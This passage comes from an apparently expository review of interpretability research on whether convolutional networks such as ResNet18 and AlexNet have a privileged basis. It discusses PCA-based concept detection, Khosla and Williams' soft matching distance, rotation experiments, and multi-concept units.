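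One fitted basis, PCA, scored low in ResNet18, with only 180 detectors and 63 concepts. These counts are a poor measure of PCA's directions because its masks covered the top 20 percent of activations. With masks that large, a concept covering less than 0.8 percent of the pixels cannot pass, while one covering 5 percent passes by chance.

Using labels helps far more than switching between methods that don't use them. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a classifier with labels for each concept that their method had found in ResNet18, and average precision reached 0.77. The layer therefore contains much better directions for these concepts than its individual units or the directions learned without labels.

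A basis that is better for naming concepts may not be better for describing what the network does. Doumanoglou and colleagues shifted activations along each direction and measured how consistently this raised or lowered the probability of each class. On a scale from 0 to 1, ResNet18's average sensitivity was 0.69 for its units and 0.63 for the learned directions. The other networks were also more sensitive to their units, mostly by tiny margins, except VGG16, which was more sensitive to the learned directions. They suggest that directions that are harder to interpret may combine several concepts and so affect many classes.

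### Matching the units of two networks

All of these scores depend on the concepts labeled in Broden. Comparing separately trained networks provides evidence that doesn't require labeled concepts. If something in training causes features to align with unit axes, these networks should learn some of the same units, though not necessarily in the same order.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a way to measure this. They show two networks the same images and record every unit's responses. If the networks have equally many units, the method pairs them off one to one so that the average correlation within pairs is as high as possible. For networks of different sizes, it lets units split their matches. With N₁ units in one network and N₂ in the other, the score is

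s = maximum over P of Σ P_ij corr(x_i, y_j)

where x_i and y_j are the responses of unit i in the first network and unit j in the second, and P_ij is the share of the matching that this pair receives. Each unit in the first network has a total share of 1/N₁ and each unit in the second a total of 1/N₂, so every unit has to find a partner and none can serve as everyone's partner.

Soft matching differs from best-partner matching when one network is much larger than the other. Suppose a network of six units contains copies of all the units of two smaller networks, which have three units each and nothing in common. If each unit in a small network were matched only to its best partner in the large one, both small networks would match the large network perfectly. The soft matching score is 0.5 for each small network, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in that small network.

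The corresponding distance adds up squared differences between responses instead of correlations. If each unit's responses have mean zero and length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2s), and the same matching minimises it. Renumbering the units leaves both measures unchanged, but rotating one network changes them. Many popular measures of network similarity don't change under rotation.

#### Rotating one of the two networks

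Khosla and Williams set out two hypotheses. The arbitrary basis hypothesis is that networks learn similar representations but orient them at random, so a further rotation should not change how well the units match. The convergent basis hypothesis is that networks learn similar units, so rotating one network should lower the matching score.

They applied a random rotation gradually, as Bau and colleagues had done with AlexNet, and ran the test on early and late convolutional layers in three comparisons:

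- ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights
- ResNet20 and VGG16
- networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes

In all three, the score was highest with the original units and fell gradually as the rotation increased. Khosla and Williams plot the decline as curves but don't state its size in the text. For scale, if two networks had identical sets of 256 independent units with equal variance, a full rotation would lower the score from 1 to less than 0.2, because no rotated unit would correlate strongly with any original one. The real networks match far from perfectly even before rotation, and Khosla and Williams describe their bases as similar but "obviously not identical".

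Many of the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer are recognisable edge detectors, but after a random rotation, hardly any sign of edges remains.

#### The missing untrained control

Khosla and Williams didn't run the test on untrained networks, which might give the same result. After ReLU, many units may be more active for the same images, such as those with strong contrast. Suppose that this alone gives any unit in one network a correlation of 0.3 with any unit in the other. The matching score is then 0.3, although the networks share no particular unit. A random rotation mixes the units using positive and negative weights, so about half of the rotated units respond less to strong contrast, and the average correlation falls to around zero. The score would decline smoothly with rotation, as the convergent basis hypothesis predicts.

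Comparing two untrained networks would show how much of the decline arises this way. Another check would be to subtract each image's average activation over all units before the matching. The effect would probably not disappear completely under either check, because the edge filters look so different before and after rotation, but it is hard to say how much would remain in the late layers. De Varda and colleagues included an untrained control, but they tested a part of language models that has no ReLU.

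Khosla and Williams also used the score to compare networks with brain scans. Networks trained to recognise objects matched the ventral visual stream, which neuroscientists associate with object recognition, better than they matched two other visual pathways. Khosla and Williams didn't rotate the networks in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether units match the brain better than mixtures of units do.

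### Shared units without names

Shared units strengthen the case for a privileged basis because they rule out two possible explanations for the drop under rotation. The matching uses neither Broden's choice of concepts nor the 0.04 threshold, so the unrotated basis's advantage can't come from either. Networks with different starting weights also show the advantage, so it can't be an accident of one training run. Khosla and Williams suggest ReLU as the likely cause, which agrees with Brown and colleagues' finding that later layers can't compensate for a rotation before ReLU.

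A unit can recur in many networks without matching any concept that people have a name for. Khosla and Williams say that most hidden units aren't semantically meaningful, as far as anyone can tell, but still matter for the network's performance. The score measures only whether two units respond to the same images, so two units that respond to the same odd mixture of textures match as well as two dog detectors would.

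Fong and Vedaldi list 13 units in AlexNet's conv5 layer that each score above 0.15 for several concepts, and suggest that such units may respond to coherent patterns without a clear human label. One unit matches horses, sheep and cows about equally well and seems to respond to the torso of a farm animal. Another matches bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths, paisley and the texture "swirly", apparently because it responds to circular, swirling patterns. The label "swirly" nearly describes this second pattern, but the unit's IoU for it is only 0.18, compared with 0.28 for labyrinths. Both patterns are regular enough that other networks might well learn them.

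A unit can also have a label without being shared between networks. A random filter that matches sky gets a label, but there is no reason to expect the same filter in another network with different random weights. One could test how closely labels and sharing are related by matching the units of two trained networks, then checking how often matched units get the same Network Dissection label and whether labeled units have closer matches than unlabeled ones.
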